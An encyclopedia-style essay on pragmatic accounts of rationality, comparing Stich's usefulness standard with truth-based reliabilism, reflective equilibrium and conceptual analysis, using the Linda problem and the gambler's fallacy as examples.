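# Pragmatic Accounts of Rationality: Judging Reasoning by Its Usefulness, by Truth or by Reflective Equilibrium

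## What are we asking when we ask whether someone reasons well?

Pragmatic accounts of rationality belong to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief. On these accounts, reasoning is a tool, and one way of reasoning is better than another if it does more to bring about what people value. The modern debate centres on the version in Stephen Stich's *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). Stich, a philosopher who had worked closely with psychologists, proposed it to replace views that tie good reasoning to truth, to the reasoner's own considered judgements, or to the analysis of concepts such as justification.

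Philosophers had long tried to improve the way people reason, but a series of experiments begun in the early 1970s gave the subject its present shape. Psychologists gave short problems to intelligent people who were neither tired nor upset, and most of the participants gave answers that break elementary rules of logic or probability. The best known of these problems concerns an imaginary woman named Linda.

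### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Tversky and Kahneman were mainly interested in two of them, "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

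Among 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. So did 90% of 53 graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course, and 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses.

The ranking conflicts with a very simple piece of mathematics. Every bank teller either is or is not an active feminist, so

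P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist).

The last term cannot be less than zero, so P(teller and feminist) can never be greater than P(teller). This is the conjunction rule, and psychologists call violating it the conjunction fallacy.

When a feminist bank teller is also on the list, people might read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make the popular ranking sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to rule this out. They asked 119 new students to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives nobody a reason to read the statements as exclusive, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. They changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of 75 students still made the error. When they asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56%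 chose the conjunction. The only group that mostly answered correctly was 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. They used the rating scale, and 36% of them still made the error.

The format of the question still makes a large difference. In a problem about heart attacks, the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked for a number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, also cite an error rate of 70% in a study that asked for likelihoods from 0 to 100 and 22% in one that asked for counts. In an experiment of their own, adults made the error less often when they thought aloud in problems about people's characters, but not in problems about drawing coloured chips from a bag.

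Tversky and Kahneman argue that people answer this way because they judge probability by resemblance. A separate group of students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembles a typical member of each class, and their average rankings were almost identical to those for probability (a correlation of .98). Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" ranks between the two.

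Suppose that most people did understand what the experimenters wanted. Their answer is still open to three objections. It breaks a theorem of probability. It comes from a habit that will lead people to overestimate how common some things are. It can also cost them money, since a bet on "bank teller" pays whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" pays, and might pay when the other does not. Any one of these is enough to fault the answer, so the Linda problem is a good introduction to the subject, but it cannot settle which objection is fundamental.

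### Describing, prescribing and grading

Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, distinguish three easily confused tasks. The descriptive task is to find out how people actually reason and what goes on in their minds when they do. The normative task is to say how they should reason. The evaluative task is to judge how well their actual reasoning meets that standard. In the Linda problem, the finding that 89% of a group ranked the conjunction higher is descriptive, and the rule that nobody ought to rank a conjunction above one of its parts is normative. The judgement that most people reason badly about Linda is evaluative, and it depends on both the finding and the rule.

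So a grade for someone's reasoning can be no more secure than the norm used to assign it. Psychologists can repeat the experiment and still not know whether they graded the answers correctly. In *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, Stich makes the same point about Aristotle's claim that human beings are rational animals. To test it, we have to know both how people reason and what it is to reason rationally.

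The subject here is the normative task, and comparing reasoning with language shows what is peculiar about it. French and Chinese speakers have absorbed different rules, yet hardly anyone would ask which set is correct. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, points out that most people see reasoning differently. If another culture, or our own descendants, revised their beliefs in a very different way, it would seem to make sense to ask whose way was better. But it is hard to say what "better" means in that question.

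Stich and most of the other writers in this debate want to assess reasoning strategies, which are repeatable ways of forming or revising beliefs. They don't focus on single beliefs because a belief can be true by luck or false despite a sound method. Judging probability by resemblance is one such strategy. It gives the wrong answer in the Linda problem, but Tversky and Kahneman themselves note that typical things tend to be common, and Marshall and Meins give the example of taking someone in a police uniform for a police officer. So one wrong answer does not show that a person would be better off without the strategy. To show that, we would have to know how well the strategy does across the problems the person meets, and what the person could use instead.

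### The default answer: follow logic and probability

Most psychologists who call the popular answer a mistake rely, often without saying so, on what the philosopher Edward Stein named the standard picture. On this view, reasoning well means following principles based on logic, probability theory and the theory of rational choice. For example, the conjunction rule yields the principle that we should not treat a conjunction as more probable than either of its parts. Samuels and colleagues grant that the standard picture is attractive because it allows fairly precise judgments and, since mathematical truths hold everywhere, fits the old idea that the norms of reason are the same for every thinker.

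But there is more than one logic to follow. In classical logic, "it is not the case that not-A" implies A. In intuitionistic logic, which some philosophers and mathematicians prefer, it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes a problem for logical pluralists, who hold that several such systems are equally correct. If one of two truth-preserving logics allows a person to reach more true conclusions than the other, that seems to be a reason to prefer it. Anyone who chooses a logic for that reason no longer treats its rules as final, but judges them by how well they serve a purpose.

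None of this justifies the popular answer about Linda, because the conjunction rule, as Tversky and Kahneman observe, also holds in the main rivals to standard probability theory. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has objected that probabilities are frequencies, so talk of the probability of a single event, such as Linda's being a bank teller, is meaningless and cannot violate any rule. Samuels and colleagues have a good reply. If the question is meaningless, people should be baffled by it, but the participants gave systematic answers.

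A deeper difficulty is getting from a theorem to advice. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that logical rules such as modus ponens, the pattern "p; if p then q; therefore q", are about which statements follow from which, not about belief. Reasoning is changing one's mind, which includes giving up beliefs. Suppose a traveller believes that the museum opens every Tuesday and that today is Tuesday. It follows that the museum is open. But if the traveller is standing in front of locked doors, it is sensible to give up one of the two premises rather than accept the conclusion, and logic doesn't determine which one. Alvin Goldman, the leading defender of a truth-based account, made the same point in 1986.

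Harman adds that many conclusions are not worth drawing even when they are true. "It is raining" implies "it is raining or Napoleon was a dentist", and a mind that stored every such consequence would have no room for anything else. The rule "avoid inconsistency" is not reliable either. Someone who writes a carefully researched book has good grounds for each claim in it, but also for thinking that a book of that length contains an error somewhere. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet it would be odd to abandon any of them just to restore consistency.

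Samuels and colleagues try to close the gap with a more careful translation of logic into advice: anyone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, should not believe that q is false. The traveller can obey this by giving up a premise, so it avoids Harman's first objection. But there are indefinitely many ways to turn theorems into instructions, and the theorems don't determine which to use. Philosophers have since drawn up families of these instructions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "bridge principles". In 1984 Harman still felt that logic must have some special connection with reasoning, though nobody had managed to say what it was. By 1986, according to the encyclopedia, Harman was arguing that logic is not "specially relevant to reasoning".

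The standard picture may therefore be right about many cases, including Linda's, and still not explain why we should follow its principles.

### Rules or results

On one view, reasoning well consists in following the correct rules. Philosophers call this view deontological, by analogy with ethical theories on which right action consists in obeying moral rules. The alternative is the consequentialist view that a way of reasoning is good because of what it tends to produce. A consequentialist can still recommend rules, even the rules of probability theory, but only as a means to good results.

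Samuels and colleagues ask why anybody should care whether reasoning follows the rules. If people should follow them because doing so leads to more accurate beliefs or better decisions, then the results justify the rules. If the rules apply whatever the results, then someone who uses a more effective method instead must count as irrational, which Samuels and colleagues find very hard to accept. They also consider the psychologist Jonathan Baron's suggestion that rules and results never give conflicting standards, because following decision theory gives people the best long-run chance of satisfying their desires. They reply that people do not live long enough for this to help, because the long run in question is infinite.

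The argument is strong, though not quite neutral, since Stich is one of its three authors. A defender of rules can coherently say that consistency is worth having for its own sake, as some people say of honesty, but in saying so concedes that the dispute is now about what is worth having.

The main candidates for a standard can now be put side by side:

- **Reflective equilibrium.** A strategy is good if its rules survive a process, first described by Nelson Goodman, in which people adjust their general rules and their particular judgements until the two agree.
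- **Conceptual analysis.** To find out how to reason, work out what everyday concepts such as justification involve, and then reason in the way that they pick out.
- **Truth.** A strategy is good to the extent that it yields true beliefs, which reliabilists measure by the proportion of its beliefs that are true.
- **Usefulness.** A strategy is good if it is likely to lead to the things that the relevant person values for their own sake, as Stich holds.

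Truth and usefulness are results of reasoning, while reflective equilibrium is a test for its rules. Conceptual analysis could lead to either kind of standard. Goldman's analysis of justification, for example, leads to a form of reliabilism, which is a standard based on results.

### The genie

To compare these candidates, we need to distinguish instrumental from intrinsic value. A thing has instrumental value for someone who wants it because of what it leads to, and intrinsic value for someone who wants it for itself. Most people who want a correct belief about when a train leaves want it in order to catch the train. Someone who wonders whether there is life on other planets may want the truth purely for its own sake. The same thing can have both kinds of value, and it can have one for one person and neither for another.

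Stich's use of the distinction grew out of the experiments. In a 1991 summary of *The Fragmentation of Reason*, he recalls reading the psychologists and wondering how people might be helped to reason better. Part of this is an empirical question about which kinds of teaching or training change how people think, and the lower error rate among Tversky and Kahneman's statistics students is relevant to it. The other part is which changes would be desirable, and Stich proposes a thought experiment to address it.

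A very powerful genie offers a person several changes to the way they form and update beliefs, and describes the result of each. One would give the person more justified beliefs and fewer unjustified ones, and another would give them more true beliefs and fewer false ones. The person must decide which offers to accept, if any. Because the genie can do anything, they can set aside for now what a change would require and whether it is feasible, and consider only whether they want the result. Stich argues that nobody has grounds for accepting an offer unless its result is valuable intrinsically, instrumentally, or both.

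In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (1991), a reply to critics, Stich stresses that the genie leaves the world as it is. The genie changes only the process that produces beliefs, so a person who believes that a bridge is safe does not get a safer bridge. The choice is therefore between cognitive strategies, not between better and worse worlds.

The genie thought experiment replaces the question "which way of reasoning is better?" with "which would you choose?", and that substitution can be challenged. Someone who thinks reasoning should be judged by truth, whatever people prefer, can say that a person who refuses the more accurate mind has chosen to reason worse. The thought experiment doesn't refute this objection, but it raises the question of why anyone should want what the critic calls better reasoning. Stich predicts that most people, once they see clearly what the genie is offering,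 will find little to tempt them in either justified or true beliefs.

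## Does reasoning become good by fitting our considered judgements?

People usually defend a rule of reasoning by pointing to cases in which it gives the right answer, and defend an answer by pointing to a rule. This looks circular. In *Fact, Fiction and Forecast*, first published in the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that the circle is harmless and that neither rules nor answers need any other justification.

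Goodman was responding to David Hume's problem of induction. We expect bread to nourish us tomorrow because it has nourished us in the past, but we can suppose without contradiction that it will poison us instead. The problem is what justifies our expectation. In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, Stich and Nisbett (1980) describe Goodman's main move as the strategic one of settling what a justification would be before looking for one. A justification can't be a guarantee that the prediction will come true, because good inductive arguments sometimes have false conclusions. Goodman therefore looked at how we justify rules of deduction and proposed that we justify rules of induction in the same way.

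### Goodman's procedure

We start with the particular inferences we make and accept, and with general rules that seem to describe them. We amend a rule if it yields an inference we will not accept, and we drop an inference if it breaks a rule we will not amend. We keep adjusting each to the other until they agree, and in Goodman's view this agreement is all the justification either needs.

Suppose someone reasons, "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained", and takes this to follow the rule "if p then q; q; therefore p". The same rule leads from "if Rex is a cat, Rex is a mammal" and "Rex is a mammal" to "Rex is a cat", even when Rex is a dog. Hardly anyone will accept that conclusion, so the rule has to change. In the Linda problem, the judgement can change instead. Someone who judges "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller", and then learns the conjunction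 rule and finds it impossible to give up, will drop that judgement.

Goodman does not explain what to do when the rule and the inference are equally hard to give up. Stich and Nisbett suspect that Goodman would have accepted any of a wide range of solutions.

John Rawls used a version of the procedure to defend principles of justice, and he named its end state reflective equilibrium. He wanted the procedure to start from considered judgements, roughly those we make confidently, without hesitation and when we are not upset. They need not be about particular cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, judgements differ from principles because they are the views a person actually holds, while principles are candidate descriptions of that person's outlook.

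The claim that rules in reflective equilibrium are justified can be read in two ways. On the constitutive reading, being justified consists in being in equilibrium, as being a triangle consists in being a closed figure with three straight sides. On the evidential reading, equilibrium is a good sign that a rule is justified, but its justification consists in something else. Stich thinks Goodman meant the constitutive claim, partly because Goodman locates the justification in the agreement itself, and partly because the evidential claim would leave the theory oddly incomplete, with a test for justification but no account of what justification is. Only the constitutive reading makes reflective equilibrium a rival to truth and usefulness as a standard for reasoning.

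### Cohen's defence of ordinary reasoners

If the norms of reasoning come from our own judgements, it is hard to see how most of us could turn out to be bad at reasoning. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this thought into an argument that no experiment could show people to be incompetent reasoners. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

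1. The evidence for a theory of how we ought to reason consists of intuitions, which are untutored inclinations to judge that a particular inference is right or wrong.
2. The best such theory is the simplest set of rules that fits most of these intuitions. A few exceptions don't matter, just as real gases can depart a little from the ideal gas laws.
3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason must also find the simplest set of rules that fits most of their intuitions.
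4. The two theories therefore contain the same rules, so the ability cannot fall short of the norm.

Cohen accepts that people make mistakes. His argument depends on a distinction from linguistics between competence, the system of rules that a speaker has absorbed, and performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. Fluent speakers say ungrammatical things when they are tired or lose track of a long sentence, but nobody concludes that they don't know their own language. Cohen treats mistakes in reasoning the same way, as lapses of attention or memory that leave the underlying competence intact.

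Some experiments fit this picture well. The psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four half-covered cards and asked which covers they would have to remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The answer is the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing a blank on the right. Five of 128 university students got it right. But when the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people solved a problem with the same logical form. Cohen could say that the students already had the competence and that the abstract cards interfered with it. Other results are harder to explain as lapses. Some participants saw a card that broke the rule and agreed that it did, but still insisted that they had not needed to uncover it.

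Stich's main reply is that competence at reasoning may vary from person to person, as competence in a language does. Cohen's method would then produce several theories of how we ought to reason, and with reasoning, unlike grammar, we have to ask which is correct. Cohen could answer that each is correct for the people who have it, but then we could not criticise a stupid inference that came from a stupid rule. Siding with the majority would not help either, since most people probably ignore some well-established statistical principles.

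Whether competence varies is an empirical question, but wrong answers alone can't settle it, because Cohen can attribute any of them to performance errors. Stich conceded in 1991 that psychologists might be mistaken about any particular case, but Cohen made the stronger claim that evidence of faulty competence is impossible. That claim holds only if nobody's settled judgements could support a bad rule, and the gambler's fallacy is the standard reason to doubt this.

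### The gambler's fallacy

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that in a fair game an outcome becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. Two dice can land in 36 ways, and six of these add up to seven, so the probability of a seven is 1/6 on every throw. The probability of ten throws without a seven is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. A gambler who has just watched ten such throws has seen something fairly unusual, and may well feel that a seven is due. But the dice have no memory, and the probability of yet another miss is

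P(no seven on throw 11, given none on throws 1 to 10) = (5/6)¹¹ ÷ (5/6)¹⁰ = 5/6.

The gambler is confusing the chance of eleven misses in a row with the chance of a miss after ten misses. The first was about 13% before any throws. The second is about 83%, the same as on any other throw. If a casino pays $4 in winnings on a successful $1 bet on seven, the bet loses about 17 cents on average, even after ten misses. A gambler who doubles the stake because a seven seems due therefore doubles the average loss.

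Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued that this rule can pass Goodman's test. Many people reason this way, and there is no reason to think they would reject the rule if someone spelled it out for them. Some reflective people have endorsed it in print. One was Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when his *Elements of Logic* first appeared. In the 1874 edition, he considers a face of a die that has failed to come up in a great many throws, and concludes that "the chances of its coming up are stronger and stronger", until they approach certainty.

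For someone like Coppée, the rule and the particular inferences agree. On the constitutive reading, then, both are justified, and the gambler who doubles the stake is reasoning well. Stich and Nisbett think this refutes Goodman.

They have other examples, including one about medical treatment. Suppose that 581 of 664 treated patients recovered, and so did 287 of 328 untreated patients. The recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups, so the figures provide no evidence that the treatment works. When psychologists showed people data like these, many concluded that the treatment was effective because so many treated patients had recovered. They were also willing to endorse the general rule they seemed to be using, that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely.

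Stich and Nisbett admit that there is less evidence that people accept such rules on reflection than that they follow them. Stich later argued that the objection does not depend on how the experiments turn out. If justification consists in equilibrium, any rule a person could bring into equilibrium would be justified for that person. Someone could surely bring the gambler's rule into equilibrium, and few of us would call that person's bets justified.

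A defender of Goodman can reply that the equilibrium is unstable, because people give up the gambler's fallacy when someone explains it to them. Stich and Nisbett found that this often works. They would ask whether past throws have any causal influence on future ones, and people who said no could not explain how a run of misses could change the odds. But Stich and Nisbett also tried to persuade a few people who rejected the fallacy to accept it. They told them that a fair coin must produce about as many tails as heads in the long run, so extra tails have to follow a run of heads. These people began to doubt themselves, and Stich and Nisbett stopped there for moral reasons.

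The argument Stich and Nisbett used on those people is a bad one. After ten heads in a row, another 1,000 tosses will produce about 500 heads, making 510 out of 1,010, or 50.5%. The proportion approaches one half without any extra tails, because the first ten tosses become a smaller share of the total. So further reflection could have corrected the people they confused. *Reflective intuition and the Copi card problem* defends this optimism about reflection with a probability puzzle in which a naive intuition gives the right answer for the wrong reason, a more reflective one gives a wrong answer, and a still more reflective one gives the right answer for the right reason. But someone who stops at the middle stage has reflected more than a beginner and has a worse answer. If the defender says that only the final equilibrium counts, we need a reason to believe that everyone would reach the same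 one.

A bolder defender could insist that the fallacy is justified for those who accept it on reflection. By 1988 Stich had heard people say this in conversation but knew of nobody who had defended it in print.

### Wide equilibrium, experts and evidence

Goodman's version is now called narrow reflective equilibrium because it involves only rules of inference and judgements about particular inferences. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and Norman Daniels developed, the rules must also fit a person's other convictions, such as views about meaning, knowledge and causation. This seems to help with the case of the gambler, whose rule fits badly with the belief that earlier throws of the dice don't affect later ones.

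Wide equilibrium also makes counterexamples harder to find, since it is very difficult to know what anyone would believe after thinking through all of their philosophical views. Stich calls this a dubious virtue. Someone could still reach a wide equilibrium that includes a terrible rule, and some philosophical views would make that more likely. A gambler who believes that fate evens out wins and losses will find that the gambler's fallacy fits that belief very well.

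Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, offer a better version of the repair, suggesting that the wider set of beliefs should include theories about when our intuitions are reliable. Someone who knows that people judge random sequences badly then has a reason to distrust the feeling that a seven is due. This is good advice, but it helps only people who have a sound theory of their own reliability. Gamblers who trust their hunches may have a theory that supports those hunches.

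Stich and Nisbett tried a different repair by changing whose judgements count. They proposed that a rule is justified if it fits the reflective practice of the relevant experts. Statisticians reject the gambler's fallacy, so it is not justified for anyone, however much thought the gambler has given it. The proposal also fits how educated people behave, since they defer to authorities about whether a theorem is valid or what caused an air crash.

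But a person can say, "I know that the experts reject this rule, and I think they are wrong," without contradiction, though it may be foolish. It would be a contradiction if "justified" meant "accepted by the experts". Stich and Nisbett therefore settled on a looser account, in which calling a rule justified means that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker considers appropriate. They accepted that some disputes about justification would then have no rational solution, and that power, personal style and historical accident would decide them.

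In 1983 the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pointed out that this allows a group to take a charismatic but deranged guru as its expert. Any wild rule in equilibrium for the guru would then be justified by the group's standards, yet we would not want to call the followers rational for using it. Stich came to agree, and added that even a whole community of recognised experts could endorse absurd rules under the influence of an ideology.

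The obvious way to exclude the guru is to require a track record. We trust statisticians about dice because people who follow their advice make better predictions and lose less money. But if we choose experts for that reason, their reasoning is good because of its results, and their equilibrium is only a convenient guide to which reasoning is good.

This is in effect the evidential reading, and retreating to it answers the counterexamples. Evidence can mislead, so a bad rule can be in equilibrium without refuting the view. The evidential reading also gives sensible weight to careful reflection, since checking rules against cases exposes many mistakes. But reflective equilibrium is then no longer what makes one reasoning strategy better than another. We would need another standard to judge how good the evidence is, and for whom.

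Cohen defended his position in a 1991 reply to Stich, saying that everyone with an intellectual conscience is convinced that they can, at least in principle, teach anyone else the correct rules of inference. If so, no fallacy could remain in anyone's reflective equilibrium permanently. Stich found this baffling because Cohen had not explained what "in principle" meant or how teaching differed from changing people's minds with drugs or surgery. Stich also thought that, on any nontrivial reading, the claim is false of people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia.

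The reply is fair to Cohen's wording, but Cohen could limit the claim to healthy adults without losing much. Cohen also argued that we can expect agreement about reasoning even if people never agree about ethics, because different people may value different possible worlds but there is only one actual world to know. Stich suspected that this argument had some merit and did not know how to answer it. This leaves a prediction that people who begin with different judgements, and adjust them carefully enough, will end up with the same rules.

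### Formal models

For decades nobody could examine that prediction closely, because descriptions of reflective equilibrium were too vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model that a computer can run. It contains a fixed stock of sentences and a list of which sentences imply which others. A simulated reasoner has a set of commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a small set of principles drawn from the same stock. Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

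score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness.

Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. Faithfulness is lower when the reasoner has abandoned more of its original commitments. The modeller chooses the weights a, s and f, which add up to one. The reasoner picks the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

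One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. A reasoner who starts by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5 has an inconsistent set of commitments. It ends up adopting sentence 1 as its only principle, giving up sentence 2 and keeping the rest, as an informal account would lead us to expect. With 500 random starting points, 95% of the runs ended in a state with the highest possible score. In three quarters of those, the theory implied all of the reasoner's commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium.

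The highest-scoring state isn't always unique. A reasoner who starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7 can score equally well with sentence 1 or sentence 2 as its principle, although the two are incompatible, and the program chooses between them at random. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe a much larger set of simulations with the same model. A single starting point fairly often led to a single result, but two different starting points led to the same result much less often. Still, reasoners' positions were more likely to be compatible at the end than at the beginning, and far fewer positions could serve as an equilibrium than as a starting point. This last finding counts against the objection that reflective equilibrium could justify anything.

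Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, got a less encouraging result from a different model. Their reasoners begin with a rule and meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. When a rule conflicts with an intuition about a case, a reasoner can ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the rule, or change how strictly it applies the rule. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made modelling choices that favour agreement, but reasoners who worked alone still tended to diverge, and could do so even with the same starting rule, the same intuitions and similar ways of handling conflicts.

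In later work, which Brun and colleagues summarise, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let the reasoners see how others had classified each case and use those decisions as precedents. The more connected the reasoners were, the more likely the group was to settle on a single principle. The philosopher Folke Tersman proposes, without a formal model, that we should stop relying on a judgement when equally competent people reject it. This would remove some sources of disagreement, but Tersman concedes that it would also leave fewer judgements to help us choose between theories.

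These models counter the complaint that reflective equilibrium is too vague to assess, and they give some support to the idea that reflection reduces disagreement. They give Cohen much less support, because even in very simple settings the process doesn't reliably lead everyone to the same position. Some defenders accept that several positions can be equally justified, which may be reasonable in ethics but is harder to accept when the question is which of two ways of reasoning to use.

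Even perfect convergence would not answer Stich's objection, because nothing in the 2021 model's score depends on whether the commitments are true or useful to anyone. Suppose a reasoner starts with the gambler's rule and exactly the predictions it implies. The reasoner gets full marks for account and faithfulness, and does well on systematicity because one principle implies all the commitments. A well-connected group, such as Conee and Feldman's guru and followers, could also converge on the fallacy.

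Brun and colleagues also describe a Bayesian model, in which a reasoner's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. That would exclude the gambler's fallacy, at least if the throws in a fair game are independent by definition. But every equilibrium in this model has to satisfy those laws, so their authority does not come from the reasoner's own judgements.

### Does Stich rely on the same method?

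Stich's argument against reflective equilibrium is itself based on judgements about cases. As Beisbart and Brun point out, Stich and Nisbett appeal to intuition when they call the gambler's rule "patently" invalid. They also argue the way Goodman does, rejecting a general principle because it yields a verdict they won't accept.

This is consistent. Stich and Nisbett were testing a claim about what we mean when we call a rule justified, and what people are willing to call justified is the right evidence for that claim. They can also use Goodman's method as a source of evidence while denying that passing it is what makes a rule justified.

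The charge is stronger against Stich's positive view. In the genie thought experiment, we consider what we would choose once we understood the offers clearly. Stich says it takes a lot of work to persuade people that having more true beliefs is not especially attractive. The work consists of showing that their initial judgement, that true beliefs are worth having for their own sake, fits badly with other things they think and want. Anyone who is persuaded has adjusted a judgement to restore agreement, which is very close to wide reflective equilibrium, applied to values instead of rules of inference.

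Stich can accept most of this. On the pragmatic account, a reasoning strategy is good because of what it is likely to bring about, not because anyone would approve of it on reflection. Reflection helps people find out what they value, so its role is evidential. A critic will ask whether there is always a fact about what someone values before they have thought about it. If there isn't, reflection partly creates the values by which Stich judges reasoning. Reflective equilibrium would then be part of the standard, though it would test ends rather than rules.

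The pragmatic account would then face the same kind of counterexample, since a person could reach a stable equilibrium around very strange values. In 1988 Stich was prepared to accept that. Stich wrote that justifications come to an end somewhere, and that when two people value different things for their own sake, they may have little to say to each other. The pragmatist still has an advantage in the case of the dice. If gamblers care about money, their losses give them a reason to abandon the gambler's fallacy, even if it fits with everything else they believe.

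## Does analysing the concept of justification tell us how to reason?

By 1988, Stich thought that even a perfect description of our concept of justification would not tell us how to reason. He had found the search for one appealing for some years. People judge some inferences justified and others not, presumably not at random, so even if Goodman was wrong about what justification is, another philosopher might correctly describe the standard they use. We could then apply that standard to any way of reasoning, including those of other cultures.

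Stich calls this use of conceptual analysis "analytic epistemology". He has some doubts about whether there is a single standard to describe. People often sort things into categories by comparing them with a few familiar examples. If they judge justification this way and have different examples in mind on different occasions, no single test will fit all their verdicts. But in his main argument Stich supposes that philosophers can find the correct analysis, and asks why anyone should care about it.

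### Goldman's framework

Stich's main target is Alvin Goldman's *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). For Goldman, a belief is justified if the right rules permit it. A rule might permit people who seem to see a cup to believe that there is a cup in front of them. As Alston explains in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, the rules concern the whole process that leads to a belief, so someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument but reaches its conclusion on a hunch is not justified in believing it.

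Philosophers disagree about which rules are right, so Goldman needs a criterion for choosing between them. One candidate is that following the rules produces a coherent set of beliefs, and another is that the rules are in reflective equilibrium. Goldman prefers a criterion of truth, on which the rules are right if the processes they permit produce a high enough proportion of true beliefs. He tentatively sets the minimum somewhere above one half.

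Philosophers also disagree about the criterion, and Goldman uses intuition to choose between the candidates. He works out what each criterion implies about particular cases and compares the results with what we are inclined to say before we have a theory. For him, the correct criterion is the one that fits the idea of justification "embraced by everyday thought or language". He therefore argues for reliabilism on the grounds that it matches what we ordinarily mean by justification.

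Goldman had to define his criterion in an odd way to match what we mean by "justified". Suppose a person has experiences just like ours but lives in a world where a powerful demon produces them all. Nearly all of this person's perceptual beliefs are false, yet many people judge them to be as justified as our own. Perception would fail Goldman's criterion if we counted true beliefs in the demon's world. Goldman therefore counted them in "normal worlds", which are possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable in normal worlds, so the victim's beliefs are justified.

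Alston's counterexample is a possible world in which a kindly god makes people's spontaneous fantasies generally true, and people are born with a tendency to believe them. Believing one's fantasies is not reliable in normal worlds, so on Goldman's account these people's beliefs are unjustified, which seems wrong to Alston. Goldman had already changed his theory in 1988, when he distinguished weak justification, which the demon's victim has, from strong justification, which depends on how reliable a process is in worlds close to the believer's own.

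The two philosophers also disagree about a man who dozes through a lecture on "brain state B" and comes away with a firm hunch that he is in that state. Suppose nobody can believe this without being in state B, so the belief is always true. Goldman thinks the man obviously doesn't know that he is in state B, but Alston thinks he does. Alston calls their dispute "a family squabble", since both think justification depends on reliability. If even they have different intuitions, the "common core" that Goldman hoped to find in everyday thought may be small.

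The normal-worlds clause has a more worrying consequence. In a passage that Kornblith (1993) quotes in *Epistemic Normativity*, Goldman says that what we presume about the world fixes the meaning of "justified", "whether we are right or not". Suppose our general beliefs include the false belief that people's faces reveal their characters. Judging strangers by their faces is then reliable in normal worlds, so on the 1986 analysis the resulting beliefs are justified, even though the method doesn't work in the actual world. Justification of that kind wouldn't help parents choose a babysitter.

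### Stich's argument

Stich's argument does not depend on the details of Goldman's analysis. It has roughly these steps:

1. Our concept of justification is one of many possible concepts for assessing reasoning.
2. Nothing favours it over the others except that it is the one we happen to have.
3. For most people, that is no reason to want their reasoning to satisfy it.
4. So the discovery that a reasoning strategy satisfies our concept of justification gives most people no reason to use the strategy.

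Goldman's revisions make the first step easy to accept. We could count true beliefs in the actual world, in nearby worlds or in normal worlds, and each choice gives a different concept. Goldman even said he was open to being persuaded that the ordinary concept could be improved. Kornblith, who rejects Stich's pragmatism, thinks Goldman thereby concedes Stich's point. We can't find out whether another standard would be better just by consulting the one we have.

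The second step is more open to challenge. If Goldman's analysis is right, justified beliefs come from reliable processes, so people who want true beliefs have a reason to want justified ones. Stich agrees, but says that this reason comes entirely from their wanting true beliefs. If philosophers found that justification has nothing to do with truth, these people would lose interest in justification and go on looking for reliable methods, so they never needed the analysis. This seems right to most critics of the programme, and it moves the debate from the meaning of "justified" to the value of truth.

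A similar argument appeared earlier, in a dispute about induction. In 1952 the British philosopher Peter Strawson argued that we can easily show inductive reasoning to be reasonable, because having inductive support is part of what we mean when we call a belief about the world reasonable. In 1957 the American philosopher Wesley Salmon replied that, if this is all "reasonable" means, it isn't clear why anyone should want to be reasonable. He said most of us want the methods "best suited to the attainment of our ends".

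An imaginary community shows the force of Salmon's reply. Its members make predictions from tea leaves and call a belief "leafable" if the leaves support it. Their philosophers can copy Strawson and prove that reading tea leaves is leafable, and their proof is as good as his. But neither proof would help someone who wants to know which mushrooms are poisonous.

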